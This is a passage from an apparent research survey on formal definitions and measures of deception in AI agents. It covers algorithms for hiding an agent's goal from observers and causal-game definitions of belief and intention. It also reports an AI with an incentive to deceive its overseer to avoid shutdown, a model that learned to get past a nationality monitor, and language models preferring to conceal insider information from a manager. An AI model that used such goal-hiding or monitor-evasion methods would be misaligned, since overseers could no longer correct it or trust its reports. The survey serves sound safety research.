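*Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) gives the definition behind most of this work. A step is truthful if it leaves the observer believing that the real goal is strictly more probable than every other goal, and deceptive otherwise. For the robot bound for A, the step west is truthful and the other three are deceptive, including the step north, which leaves the two bays equally probable.

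Masters and Sardina also measure simulation, or showing something false, as the probability of the most likely wrong goal minus the probability of the real one. The difference is −0.76 for the step west, 0 for north and south, and 0.76 for east. Unlike entropy, this measure distinguishes a confident observer who is wrong from one who is right.

An observer who sees the whole journey must eventually learn the truth, since the agent stops at its goal. Every path therefore has a last deceptive point, after which the real goal stays ahead until the agent arrives. An agent can delay this point for as long as it likes by looping or backtracking, but there is a limit to how close to the goal the point can lie. Around each goal there is a zone in which that goal is always the most probable, whatever path the agent took to get there. For an observer who judges goals by travel cost, the radius of that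 zone is at least

min over g′ of [cost(g, g′) + cost(s, g) − cost(s, g′)] / 2

where s is the start, g the real goal and g′ any other goal. In the warehouse the bays are 8 steps apart and each is 10 steps from the start, so the radius is (8 + 10 − 10) / 2 = 4. The robot can go six steps north without revealing anything, but it has to make the last four steps west in plain sight.

Masters and Sardina judge a path by how close the agent gets to its goal before the last deceptive point, rather than by how long the deception lasts. If they used duration, a robot could score well just by circling a false goal for a long time.

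### The ambiguity and irrationality models

An obvious way to build a deceptive agent is to pay it a weighted sum of its ordinary reward and a deception score:

L = (1 − ω) r + ω d

Here r is the ordinary reward, d is the deception score, and ω is a weight between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues point out that an agent trained on this sum behaves optimally only if its model of the observer is correct, which is unlikely. The two terms may also differ greatly in size, which makes ω hard to choose. Liu and colleagues propose two simpler rules that need only a table of Q-values for each candidate reward function.

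Under the ambiguity model, the agent takes the action that leaves the observer most uncertain:

π(o, s) = arg max over a in A⁺(s) of −Σᵢ P(rᵢ | o, a) log₂ P(rᵢ | o, a)

A⁺(s) contains only the actions that make progress towards the real goal, so the agent eventually reaches it. The original paper has "arg min" in the formula, but that would make the agent as transparent as possible, which contradicts the accompanying text. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains* (Lewis and Miller, 2023) gives the formula with "arg max".

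As the agent travels, some of the false goals stop being plausible. If the agent tries to keep them all plausible, it zigzags between them and its path becomes much longer. The ambiguity model therefore drops a false goal from the calculation when an action would lead away from it, and may add it back later. In the warehouse, the robot would go north for six steps and then turn west, which is as short as the most direct route.

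Under the irrationality model, the agent tries to look as though it is not pursuing any of the goals. Liu and colleagues define the irrationality of a sequence of actions as

IM(o) = 1 − maxᵢ Δᵢ(o)

If the actions make sense for even one candidate goal, IM is 1, its lowest value. It rises only when the agent's behaviour is wasteful under every candidate. The agent then chooses

π(o, s) = arg max over a of (1 − α) Q′(s, a) + α IM(o, a)

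where Q′ is the Q-value for the real goal, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and α sets the weight on irrationality.

In the warehouse, IM is 1 for a step west, north or east and 3 for a step south. With α = 0.3, west and north both score 1 and south scores 0.9, so the robot makes progress. Above α = 1/3, the robot prefers the most wasteful move available. At α = 0.5, for example, south scores 1.5 and the robot moves away from both bays. In one of Liu and colleagues' illustrations, with α at 0.3, the agent spends part of its journey wandering around a corner of the map.

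### Tests on an algorithm and on people

Liu and colleagues compared an honest agent with one ambiguity agent and two irrationality agents on 40 path-planning maps and 10 maps from the game Pac-Man. A goal-recognition program that did not account for deception estimated the agent's goal at every tenth of the path. The table gives the simulation measure averaged along the path, so a negative number means the program rated the real goal as more likely than the others on average.

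| Agent | Average simulation |
|---|---|
| Honest | −0.24 |
| Ambiguity | −0.16 |
| Irrationality, lower weight | −0.13 |
| Irrationality, higher weight | −0.009 |

All three deceptive agents differed from the honest one by more than chance would explain, though only narrowly for the ambiguity agent (p = 0.04). None raised the average above zero. The program's confidence in the right answer fell, but on average it did not come to favour a wrong one.

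The three deceptive agents travelled farther than the honest one. The ambiguity agent took the shortest paths of the three, while the more irrational agent sometimes travelled more than four times as far as the honest agent. The more irrational agent's advantage in the table may partly reflect how the measurements work. Halfway along a very long path, an agent may have made little progress towards its goal, so the program has less to detect. Liu and colleagues conclude that the honest agent may be the best choice where deception matters only a little.

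Liu and colleagues then showed partial paths to 69 people recruited online, who estimated the probability of each destination. The participants knew that the agent might be hiding its goal. Each saw 38 paths, cut off at 25, 50 or 75 per cent of their length. After a quarter of the path, their estimates were close to random. They were less accurate than the program throughout, even about the honest agent, and generally less accurate still about the deceptive agents. The exception was the ambiguity agent on maps with three goals, where people did slightly better at the 75 per cent mark than with the honest agent. The difference was under three percentage points, which the researchers attribute mostly to noise.

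When Liu and colleagues calculated the measure from people's estimates, the honest agent also counted as deceptive, on average, early in its journey. They presume that participants who expected a trick read its direct route as a feint. So an agent that only takes the shortest path can count as deceptive under this definition because of what the observer suspects.

Lewis and Miller argue that ambiguity works on any observer, because an observer cannot tell two goals apart when the agent's actions favour both equally. That holds only if the observer would expect the same actions from an agent with either goal. An observer who knew that the ambiguity model permits only moves towards the real goal could rule out any bay the robot had moved away from. The ambiguity model and Lewis and Miller's later version of it were among the fixed methods that stopped working on Cao and colleagues' learning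 observer.

### Learning without a model of the world

Liu and colleagues calculated the Q-values for their path-planning maps by value iteration, which uses complete knowledge of the environment and gives an accurate value for every state. Most reinforcement learning is model-free, meaning the agent learns only from the results of its actions, so its Q-values are reliable only for states it has visited often.

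Lewis and Miller found that the ambiguity model fails under these conditions. It trains a separate learner for each candidate goal, and each one practises going straight to its own goal. The finished agent must cross the area between those routes, where none of the learners has spent much time. It calculates both entropy and progress from Q-values, which are unreliable in these states, so it can make moves that neither hide its goal nor bring it closer, and in some runs it never reached the goal.

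The deceptive exploration ambiguity model (DEAM) addresses this problem by training all the learners together on deceptive journeys. At each step, every learner proposes an action. The agent discards proposals that make too little progress towards the real goal and chooses among the rest, favouring those that leave the observer more uncertain. Every learner then records the outcome, along with the reward it would have received under its own candidate goal. All the learners therefore train in the states that the final policy will visit.

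The choice has to be partly random at first. Early in training the Q-values are poor, and a learner with unusually large values distorts the entropy calculation in favour of its own proposals. If the agent always took the proposal with the highest entropy, it would keep choosing that learner's proposals, and the reward the learner collected would reinforce the error. DEAM reduces the randomness as training goes on.

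On the grid maps, DEAM reached its goal at about 1.1 times the cost of the shortest path, compared with 1.6 times for the model-free version of the ambiguity model. It hid its goal about as well as the version with full knowledge of the map. In a second environment, which reused most of the same maps but let agents move at any angle, the original ambiguity model appeared most deceptive towards the end of its journeys. Lewis and Miller attribute this to the runs in which it never reached the goal. Because an agent that never arrives doesn't reveal its destination, a measure of how well agents hide their goals means little without a measure of whether they reach them.

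Lewis and Miller also had a pirate chase the agent towards whichever goal looked most likely. On the grid maps the pirate caught DEAM in 54.0 per cent of trials, the fully informed ambiguity agent in 57.1 per cent, the honest agent in 64.5 per cent and the model-free ambiguity agent in 79.5 per cent. The advantage over the honest agent was smaller than they had expected, and they found two reasons. Sometimes a detour lowered the probability the pirate gave to the real goal but left that goal the most likely one, so the pirate kept its course and the agent lost time. In other cases the pirate switched to a false goal, but that goal lay on the way to the real one.

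In both cases the agent changed the pirate's belief without usefully changing what the pirate did. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* addresses this problem for an observer who can block routes or make them harder to travel. Its agents choose paths that give the observer little information that would help it decide where to intervene. A path may therefore reveal a good deal about the goal, as long as knowing this would not help the observer intervene more effectively.

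### Choosing what the observer gets wrong

The ambiguity model leaves the observer undecided. In *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025) argue that this may not be enough, because an uncertain adversary can still learn something useful. They say their approach differs from privacy because it deliberately causes incorrect inferences.

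Their observer uses inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the reward function from many recorded runs, whereas Liu and colleagues' observer sees one journey. What such an observer learns depends on how often the agent takes each action in each state. Kim and colleagues therefore describe a policy by its occupancy measure x(s, a), the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later occasions counting for less. The agent maximises

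Σ r(s, a) x(s, a) + β D(x)

The first term is the total reward, D is a deception term, and β sets how much deception counts. Below, x\* is the occupancy measure of the best honest policy.

| Kind of deception | What the observer concludes | Deception term D(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Diversionary | Something false, no matter what | Σ (x − x\*)², the distance from honest behaviour |
| Targeted | A particular falsehood that the designer chose | −Σ (x − x_tar)², the closeness to a chosen false pattern x_tar |
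| Equivocal | The real goal and a decoy are equally likely | −(visits to real goals − visits to decoys)² |

Kim and colleagues prove a limit on the reward that each kind can cost. The honest policy is always available to the agent, so the deceptive policy x_d must score at least as well on the combined objective. If R\* and R_d are the total rewards of the honest and deceptive policies, then

R\* − R_d ≤ β [D(x_d) − D(x\*)]

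For equivocal deception, D is never positive, so the agent loses at most β times the squared difference between the honest policy's visits to the real goals and its visits to the decoys. If the honest policy earns 100 points and makes 10 discounted visits to the real goal and none to the decoy, then with β = 0.1 the loss is at most 0.1 × 10² = 10 points, a tenth of the reward. If the honest policy visits both equally often, equivocal deception doesn't reduce the reward.

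For diversionary deception, D(x\*) is 0 and the bound is β [Σ x\*² + 1/(1 − γ)²]. The entries of an occupancy measure add up to 1/(1 − γ), so their squares add up to at most 1/(1 − γ)², which gives the second term. The bound for targeted deception is longer and also depends on the chosen false pattern. All three bounds are proportional to β.

These theorems limit how much reward an agent loses by deceiving, but they do not guarantee that anyone is deceived. Kim and colleagues tested whether the deception works by simulating a computer network in which an attacker tries to find the real machines among decoys. In one scenario, only one of the five machines was real. With targeted deception at β = 0.02, the attacker chose the intended decoy in all 100 runs, and the network kept 99.95 per cent of its reward.

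The results for diversionary deception changed less steadily with β. The attacker found the real machine in all 100 runs when β was 0.3 or less, and in none at 0.4, where the network still kept about 98 per cent of its reward. But at β = 0.9 the attacker found it in 42 runs. The diversionary term rewards any departure from honest behaviour, and a larger departure did not always mislead the attacker more.

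The loss of reward is small partly because of how the example is set up. The decoys earn only one per cent of the reward that a real machine earns, so the network can change their behaviour and lose almost nothing. A single robot has no decoys, so every detour reduces its own reward.

### Being hard to predict

An agent can also learn to conceal itself without being given a list of candidate goals. Shymanski, Nivison and Sen (2026), in *Surrogate-Augmented Deception in Reinforcement Learning (SAD-RL)*, train a simple program after each episode to predict the agent's actions from the situations it was in. The more accurate the predictions, the more reward the agent loses. They tested the method in a grid game, where an opponent tries to block the agent with obstacles, and in a pursuit game, where a minnow has to get past a shark.

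A moderate penalty gave the best combination of success and unpredictability, and a heavy one made the agents erratic. To check whether their agents were just acting at random, Shymanski and colleagues added noise to an ordinary agent until its actions were equally random. The noisy agent was still easier to predict. The predictors were deliberately simple and the opponents did not learn, so a more capable adversary might predict the agents more easily.

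Shymanski and colleagues call this behaviour deception, but it hides the agent's next move rather than its goal. An observer could know that the minnow is trying to reach the far wall and still be unable to predict which way it will turn next. Conversely, an agent could hide its goal while following a completely predictable route, if that route suits several goals equally well. Neither kind of hiding requires the observer to believe anything false.

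### Secrecy without a false belief

Masters and Sardina's definition counts a tie as deception. In the warehouse, an observer who gives each bay a probability of 0.5 has exactly the belief that the evidence supports. In the philosophers' terms, this observer only remains without a true belief, which Carson's definition would not count as deception.

The definition also doesn't require the robot to be hiding anything. Going six steps north and then four west is one of the shortest routes to bay A, so a robot that has no information about an observer might well take it. The definition would still class its first six steps as deceptive. Masters and Sardina accept that an optimal path can be deceptive if it is optimal for several goals. They also accept that when all goals are equally likely beforehand, every path is deceptive at its start, which implies that the robot is deceiving the observer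 before it moves.

The test can also give odd results when there are more than two goals. If the observer gives the real goal a probability of 0.34 and two others 0.33 each, the step counts as truthful, even though the other two have a combined probability of 0.66. If the probabilities are instead 0.45 for the real goal, 0.45 for another and 0.10 for the third, the step counts as deceptive, even though the observer gives the real goal a higher probability than before.

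These results follow from the choice of baseline. Masters and Sardina compare the real goal with the alternatives at a single moment. They do not consider what the observer believed earlier, or would have believed if the agent had acted differently. The test is therefore easy to compute, but it cannot distinguish an agent that keeps the observer ignorant from one that happens to be uninformative.

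Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) keep this definition almost unchanged in *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour*, and separately define obfuscation as making a dangerous goal and some other goal about equally probable. Under their definitions, an exact tie is both obfuscation and deception. They also generated loitering, which is aimless behaviour near a dangerous goal, and showed 30 people videos of deception, obfuscation and loitering. The participants found all three significantly more suspicious than efficient behaviour, and loitering stayed suspicious for the longest. So an agent can hide its goal and still reveal that it may have something to hide, which a measure based only on probabilities over goals does not capture.

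The definition also leaves out facts about the observer that affect whether hiding a goal is legitimate. Masters and Sardina's example is a convoy that must hide a passenger's destination from an assassin, and they note that some researchers prefer to call such concealment "privacy protection". The survey *AI Deception* discusses the same techniques as a safety concern, and includes deception that may be deliberate, defensive or an accidental by-product of learning. An agent that hides its goal from an overseer who would correct it solves the same mathematical problem as the convoy.

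Lewis and Miller take a partial answer from the philosopher John Danaher. On this view, deception about the outside world is a problem because it distorts the victim's view of reality, while deception about the agent's own internal state has to be judged by its motive. They place DEAM in the second group and defend it as a way to protect privacy, though they warn that others could misuse it. But the agent's goal may be what an overseer most needs to know.

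The mathematical definition also fits the overseer's case less well than the convoy's. An overseer who designed the reward function already knows it, but the agent may be hiding a different goal that it picked up in training. The definition requires the real reward function to be on the list of candidates, and it may not be possible to write such a goal as a reward function.

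## False belief and intention in causal games

Under Masters and Sardina's definition, an agent can deceive an observer who believes nothing false, and can do so without aiming to hide anything. In their 2023 extended abstract, Ward and colleagues return to Carson's definition and require both a false belief and an intention. They define belief and intention by how agents act and would act in other situations, so one can apply the definition to a program without first deciding whether programs have minds. Applying it does require a model of how the agents would act in those other situations.

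### Games as causal diagrams

Ward and colleagues use structural causal games, which Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) developed in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* by combining game theory with Judea Pearl's causal models. Each game is a diagram of variables connected by arrows. Chance variables describe the environment, decision variables belong to the agents, and utility variables hold the agents' payoffs. A solid arrow means that one variable affects another. A dotted arrow into a decision means that the agent observes the variable before deciding, and the agent does not observe variables without such an arrow.

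Every variable except the decisions has a formula that gives its value, or the probability of each value, from the variables that point to it. The agents' policies supply the formulas for the decisions. As *Discovering Agents* (2022) sets out formally, a game plus a policy for each agent is an ordinary causal model, which can be used to calculate each agent's expected utility. The policies form a Nash equilibrium if no agent could increase its expected utility by changing only its own policy.

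An intervention replaces one variable's formula, for instance by fixing its value, and leaves the other formulas unchanged. Hammond and colleagues' running example is a job market in which a hiring system sees whether a worker has a degree but not whether the worker is lazy. Suppose a new law sends every worker to university. If the hiring system keeps its old policy, a degree still counts in a worker's favour, and Hammond and colleagues call the law a post-policy intervention. If the system can adapt, it stops treating a degree as a sign of hard work, and the law is a pre-policy intervention. Any claim about what an agent "would have done" has to specify which kind of intervention it assumes.

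### The war game

Ward and colleagues' main example has two players, a signaller and a target. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows its type. The signaller either defends or retreats, and the target sees this and decides whether to attack. The target earns 1 if it attacks a weak signaller or leaves a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The signaller earns 2 for avoiding attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

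In one Nash equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if the signaller retreats. A weak signaller gets a utility of 2 by defending, but would get 1 by retreating because the target would attack. Since both strong and weak signallers defend, the target learns nothing from the defence. It still believes the signaller is strong with probability 0.9, so it expects a utility of 0.9 from holding off and 0.1 from attacking.

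### Belief as acceptance

When the signaller is weak, it is unclear at first whether the target believes anything false, because the evidence supports its 0.9 probability that the signaller is strong. Ward and colleagues treat belief as what philosophers call acceptance, which roughly means acting as though a proposition were certain. In their definition, an agent believes a proposition φ if it acts as though it knew φ was true, and would have acted differently had it known φ was false.

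To test whether the target believes a proposition φ, we add a dotted arrow that lets the target observe whether φ is true, and work out what it would do in the new game. Let φ be "the signaller is strong". A target that could observe φ would attack a weak signaller and leave a strong one alone. In the real game the target never attacks, so it acts as though it knew that φ was true, and it would have attacked had it known that φ was false. The target therefore believes that the signaller is strong, and this belief is false in one game out of ten.

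The second condition in the definition excludes irrelevant propositions. If the target's best choice doesn't depend on the weather, the target acts as though it knew it was raining and also as though it knew it was dry. Without the second condition, it would count as believing both.

Ward and colleagues argue that acceptance is the right notion for agents with incentives to influence each other's behaviour. The signaller's payoff depends on whether the target attacks, and the target's exact probability matters only if it changes that choice.

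### Why the signaller defends

According to the abstract, an agent intends to influence a variable if that influence was its reason for acting. The test is whether the agent would have chosen differently if the effect had been guaranteed whatever it did. The table gives the signaller's utility under each policy. The "honest" policy is to defend if strong and retreat if weak.

| Target's behaviour | Signaller's policy | Strong | Weak | Average |
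|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks if the signaller retreats | Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Attacks if the signaller retreats | Honest | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Never attacks | Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Never attacks | Honest | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

Always defending earns the signaller 0.1 more than honesty in the real game, but it would earn 0.1 less if the target were certain never to attack. This reversal shows that the signaller always defends in order to prevent the attack. A weak signaller that bluffs gives up the 1 point it would have earned by retreating, which is worthwhile only because bluffing earns it the 2 points for escaping attack.

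A signaller S deceives a target T about φ if three conditions hold: S intends to bring about T's decision, T believes φ although φ is false, and S does not believe φ. A weak signaller in the war game meets all three. It defends whether it is strong or weak, so its behaviour doesn't respond to φ, and it therefore counts as having no belief about its own strength even though it can observe that strength. Lacking the belief is enough under Carson's definition. A strong signaller follows the same policy but does not deceive the target, because the target's belief is true.

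### Accidents and mistakes

The same abstract uses two more examples to check that the definition excludes innocent cases. In one, a submarine honestly reports a minefield's position to another submarine, but noise distorts the message and the second submarine forms a false belief. The sender intended to influence the other submarine's course but not to cause the false belief, so it did not deceive the other submarine.

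In the other example, a tennis umpire sees the ball with 99 per cent accuracy, wrongly judges that it was in, and calls it in. The player believes the call, as the umpire intended. The belief is false, but the umpire holds it too, so the last condition fails.

### Which outcomes an agent intends

The 2023 abstract takes its account of intention from earlier work by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, including the rule that an agent intends the best possible outcome of any variable it influences. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) found that this rule gives wrong answers. Their example is a recommendation algorithm that earns reward when a user watches its videos, and earns most when the user falls asleep with the app running. The algorithm cannot make anyone fall asleep, but under the old rule it intends the user to watch only in cases where the user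 is asleep, because that is the best outcome.

Their replacement compares the agent's policy π with an alternative π̂. It fixes a set of outcomes Y, in a set of circumstances W, at the values that π would have produced. The agent intends those outcomes if

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with Y fixed in W]

and no smaller Y or W would be enough. Here E[U] is the agent's expected utility. The requirement of a smallest set excludes side effects. If Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire destroys Alice's car, he intends the payment but not the damage to the car. Had the payment been certain anyway, he would not have lit the fire, whereas certain damage to the car would have made no difference to him.

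Under the new definition, the signaller in the war game intends to cause "no attack" only when it is weak. Guaranteeing "no attack" for weak signallers alone raises the payoff for honest play from 2.8 to 3.0, lifting it above the payoff for bluffing. Guaranteeing it for strong signallers alone changes nothing, because the target would not have attacked them anyway.

The war game has a second equilibrium, in which both types retreat and the target attacks anyone who defends. A weak signaller then does what an honest one would do. Under the 2023 wording, the weak signaller still deceives the target, because its policy as a whole aims to prevent an attack and the target wrongly treats it as strong. Under the 2024 definition, only a strong signaller acts to prevent an attack, so the weak one does not deceive the target, which seems the better verdict.

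### Incentives to deceive

Before any agent has learned to play a game, a designer may want to know whether the game rewards deception. In *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) defined an incentive to deceive without referring to belief or intention. Their definition builds on two simpler incentives.

At an equilibrium, the signaller has an incentive to influence the target's decision if some policy that is worse for the signaller would have led to a different decision, whichever best response the target chose. It has an incentive to signal a variable V if this incentive to influence disappears once the target can observe V, so that its influence depends on the target not knowing V. The signaller has an incentive to deceive the target about V if it has an incentive to signal V and the target makes a different decision from the one it would have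 made had it observed V.

In the paper's example, an AI system is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned with human preferences, and it knows which it is. The AI chooses whether to help humans, and a human overseer then decides whether to shut it down. An aligned AI earns 1 for helping and loses 1 for not helping, and the payoffs are reversed for an unaligned AI. Either type also earns 10 if it stays on and loses 10 if the human shuts it down. The human earns 1 for shutting down an unaligned AI or leaving an aligned one on, and loses 1 otherwise.

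If the AI helped only when aligned, the human would shut down every AI that did not help, and the AI's average payoff would be 1. Always helping gives it an average payoff of 10, so at equilibrium it always helps and the human never shuts it down. A human who could observe the AI's type would shut it down whenever it was unaligned, whatever the AI did. The example meets every part of the definition, so the AI has an incentive to deceive its overseer.

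This equilibrium depends on the AI being equally likely to be aligned or unaligned. When every AI helps, the human expects 0 from either choice, so leaving the AI on is tied for the best response. If the AI were even slightly more likely to be unaligned than aligned, the human would do better to shut down every AI that helped, and an unaligned AI could no longer avoid shutdown by helping.

Ward and colleagues proved that, under the 2022 definition, nobody can have an incentive to deceive an agent about a variable that the agent observes. They also proved that a signaller has no incentive to deceive if its equilibrium policy is truthful, meaning that the target always acts as though it had observed V. Finally, they proved that in a two-player game where the signaller has an incentive to signal V, it has an incentive to deceive about V exactly when its policy is not truthful.

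They also proved that truthfulness is best for the target if the signaller affects the target's payoff only through the target's decision. In the shutdown game, a truthful AI would raise the human's average payoff from 0 to 1. The theorem applies to this game because the human gains nothing from the help itself. If the help were valuable, the theorem would not apply, and an unaligned AI that pretended to be helpful might leave the human better off than one that openly refused.

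The 2022 definition also covers unintended deception. In one example, an AI reports whether a diamond is still in a vault, and earns reward only for precise coordinates that the human cannot understand. The human learns nothing, so the AI has an incentive to deceive as a side effect of being accurate. The later definitions exclude this case. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues proved that an agent can intend an outcome only if the diagram has a path of arrows from the agent's decision, through that outcome, to the agent's utility. The human's conclusion about the diamond does not affect the AI's reward, so the AI cannot intend it.

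### Training agents not to deceive

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) used these definitions to train agents. It compared two methods on the war game and a betting game.

In the betting game, the signaller sees a number X, which is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and tells the target a number. The target then bets on the value of X. The signaller earns something when the bet is right, but one time in ten it would earn more if the target bet on the next number up, with 0 following 2. The honest policy always reports X, while the deceptive policy reports the next number in those cases and X otherwise. Under either policy, the target does best to bet on the reported number, because even the deceptive signaller tells the truth nine times out of ten.

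Path-specific objectives delete the arrow from the signaller's decision to the target's decision during training, so the signaller cannot learn to influence the target. In the war game, the signaller then receives only the direct payoff for the action that suits its type, so it learns to be honest. In effect, the method trains the signaller in the hypothetical situation used to test for intention, where its choice does not affect whether the target attacks.

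Shielding starts the agent with a reference policy that is known to be safe. Whenever training finds a better policy, the algorithm checks every possible starting situation to see whether the signaller would deceive the target under the new policy, using the reference policy as the alternative. If it finds no deception, the new policy becomes the reference. Otherwise the agent keeps the old one.

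| Training | War game | Betting game |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | Deceptive, highest reward | Deceptive, highest reward |
| Path-specific objectives | Honest, best reward for an honest policy | Not deceptive, but learned nothing |
| Shielding | Honest, best reward for an honest policy | Honest, best reward for an honest policy |

Path-specific objectives failed in the betting game because they block all influence on the target, and the signaller can earn reward only through that influence. Sahbane and colleagues point out that the blocked influence includes teaching, persuading and coordinating. The method would remove deception from an assistant whose job is to inform people, but it would also remove most of the assistant's usefulness.

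Both games last a single step, and their best policies can be worked out by hand. The target's policy was fixed, so the target never learned to distrust the signaller. The shield's check covers every starting situation, which would take too long in a large game. The experiments show that the definition can be implemented as a working program, but not that the program would work in a realistic environment.

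### Inferring beliefs and intentions from behaviour

Ward and colleagues acknowledge in the 2023 abstract that behaviour may not reveal an agent's beliefs and intentions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) make this problem precise in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how each affects ordinary patients. They give two causal models that fit everything the AI has seen but differ on patients whose blood pressure has been altered by another drug. In one model, the first treatment succeeds in 20 per cent of these patients and the second in 80 per cent. In the other, the figures are 80 and 40 per cent. Someone who has watched the AI treat only ordinary patients cannot know which model it follows, or which treatment it would choose for patients on the other drug.

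The best reply is that an investigator can intervene as well as watch. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that keep performing well when someone changes parts of their environment. If an agent's result stays within δ of the best possible, whichever part changes, then its choices determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility. The model's error shrinks to zero as δ does. Interventions can therefore reveal what passive observation cannot, provided that the agent adapts well to all of them.

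Ward and colleagues (2024) give a purely behavioural version of their definition of intention, in which an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy once that outcome is guaranteed. They proved that this version agrees with the one based on utilities if the agent chooses the best policy under every intervention and prefers its policy to the alternative only when its policy yields strictly more utility.

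They applied the behavioural test to agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When the coin was directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so it had not intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained on levels with the coin in many places, changed course, so it had intended to get the coin.

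A test on the language model GPT-4 went less well. The model translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, this result implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make the explosive, since it changed its behaviour once that outcome was certain. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the added sentence named the explosive. The sentence may also have led the model to give harmlessness more weight relative to helpfulness. In either case, the intervention changed more than the outcome it was meant to guarantee.

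### All-or-nothing belief

The 2023 abstract also acknowledges that a continuous measure of belief might be more precise. Another difficulty is that acceptance depends on what is at stake. If the target earned 10 for attacking a weak signaller, then when both types defend, attacking would be worth 1.0 on average and holding off 0.9, so the target would attack. By the test, it would then believe that the signaller is weak, although it would still give that a probability of only 0.1.

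A payment can produce the same effect without any misinformation. Suppose the signaller is strong with probability 0.4 and cannot send a signal, but can pay the target 0.3 for holding off. Without the payment, the target attacks, because attacking is worth 0.6 and holding off is worth 0.4. The payment raises the value of holding off to 0.7, so the target holds off. It would have attacked if it had known that the signaller was weak, so by the test it believes that the signaller is strong. Both types of signaller pay in order to prevent the attack. When the signaller is weak, all three conditions for deception therefore hold, even though the target knows the odds and has accepted a bribe.

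The definition is supposed to capture causing a false belief, but the bribe changed no belief in the ordinary sense. A defender of acceptance could answer that the signaller changed what the target was willing to act on, which is what matters in a contest. The definition could require the influence to work only through the target's ignorance, as the 2022 paper does, but the bribe might pass that test for the wrong reason, because a target that knew the signaller's type would ignore the payment. So the definition may need an independent measure of what the target believes.

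### The choice of alternative policy

The test for intention also requires an alternative policy, and the choice of alternative can change the result. Suppose we compare the bluff in the war game with "always retreat" instead of honest play. Even if the target never attacked, always retreating would average only 2.1, compared with 2.9 for the bluff. By this test, the agent then does not intend to prevent the attack, so the bluff does not count as deception.

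This exposes a weakness in shielding. Always retreating is not deceptive under the definition, so it qualifies as a safe starting policy. A shield that started from this policy would test the bluff against it, detect no deception and allow the bluff.

The natural remedy is to compare the agent's policy with every policy it could have followed, since one suitable alternative is enough to reveal an intention. The war game has only four deterministic policies, and comparison with the honest one reveals the bluff. A large environment has too many policies to check, so an investigator would have to choose a few. The honest policy is easy to identify in the war game because each type has an action that suits it, but where signals have no natural meaning, it may be unclear what honest play would be.

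### Intention in trained agents

Model-free agents do not predict the effects of their actions, but *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that they can still act with intent. It uses a legal definition that does not mention planning: a person intends a result if they want it, believe that their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. For a model-free agent, reward can stand in for desire, and training makes actions that tend to bring reward more likely. The paper acknowledges that "belief" may be too strong a word for this learned tendency.

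Whether such an agent passes the counterfactual test depends on whether the change comes before or after its policy is fixed. Suppose a model-free signaller has learned by trial and error to defend when weak, and its designers then stop its training. If they pair it with a target that never attacks, it goes on defending because its stored values have not changed, so by this test it does not intend to prevent an attack. If they let it train again with the same target, it learns that retreating now earns 3 instead of 2, and it switches. The first case is a post-policy intervention, and the second is a pre-policy intervention, to which the agent can adapt by learning.

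*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* discusses a model that raises a similar doubt. Researchers used reinforcement learning to train it to summarise loan applications for a second copy of the model, which made the decision. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have planned to get past the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit of criticising some applicants. Its output looks the same in both cases, so to distinguish them one would have to change what the monitor can detect and see whether the summaries change.

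*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives each policy an "intention quotient" between 0 and 1 instead of a yes-or-no verdict. The quotient measures how close the policy comes to achieving or avoiding a particular goal. This suits agents whose reasoning nobody can inspect, and it expresses uncertainty that the causal definitions leave out. But it doesn't measure whether the goal was the reason for the policy, so Bob's fire might score highly for destroying Alice's car even if he didn't set it for that reason.

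Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, ran something close to the counterfactual test on two language models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The models played the role of a trading system that had received a secret tip about a merger and traded on it. They were then asked whether the system had received non-public information. Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model favoured "no" before it produced an answer, so that random word choice would not be mistaken for a preference.

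In one version, the manager who would receive the report already knew about the tip, while in another she knew only what was in the report. When she did not already know, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen, even though concealment brought no financial advantage. So the models' preferences depended on whether the answer could mislead her. The effect varied greatly with wording, from 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively phrased questions to 8 points and 1 point with negatively phrased ones.

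Shkolnikov also gave the trading system the goal of maximising returns, and varied whether concealment would keep the profits or lose them. The goal made both models slightly more inclined to conceal the tip in either case. If they had been concealing it for profit, the goal should have made them less inclined to do so when concealment would lose the profits. The comparison was exploratory, and the models did not reliably register the change in payoffs, so it only weakly suggests that an agent can respond to what its listener knows without pursuing the goal stated in its instructions.

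The experiments also couldn't show where a deceptive goal came from, since it might have come from the prompt or the training data. Shkolnikov therefore declines to attribute the goal to the models. Ward and colleagues' definition doesn't depend on the goal's origin. A signaller that bluffs because its designers gave it those payoffs still intends to prevent the attack, just as a spokesperson who lies on an employer's orders still deceives the public.

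## Measuring deception by its effect on the listener

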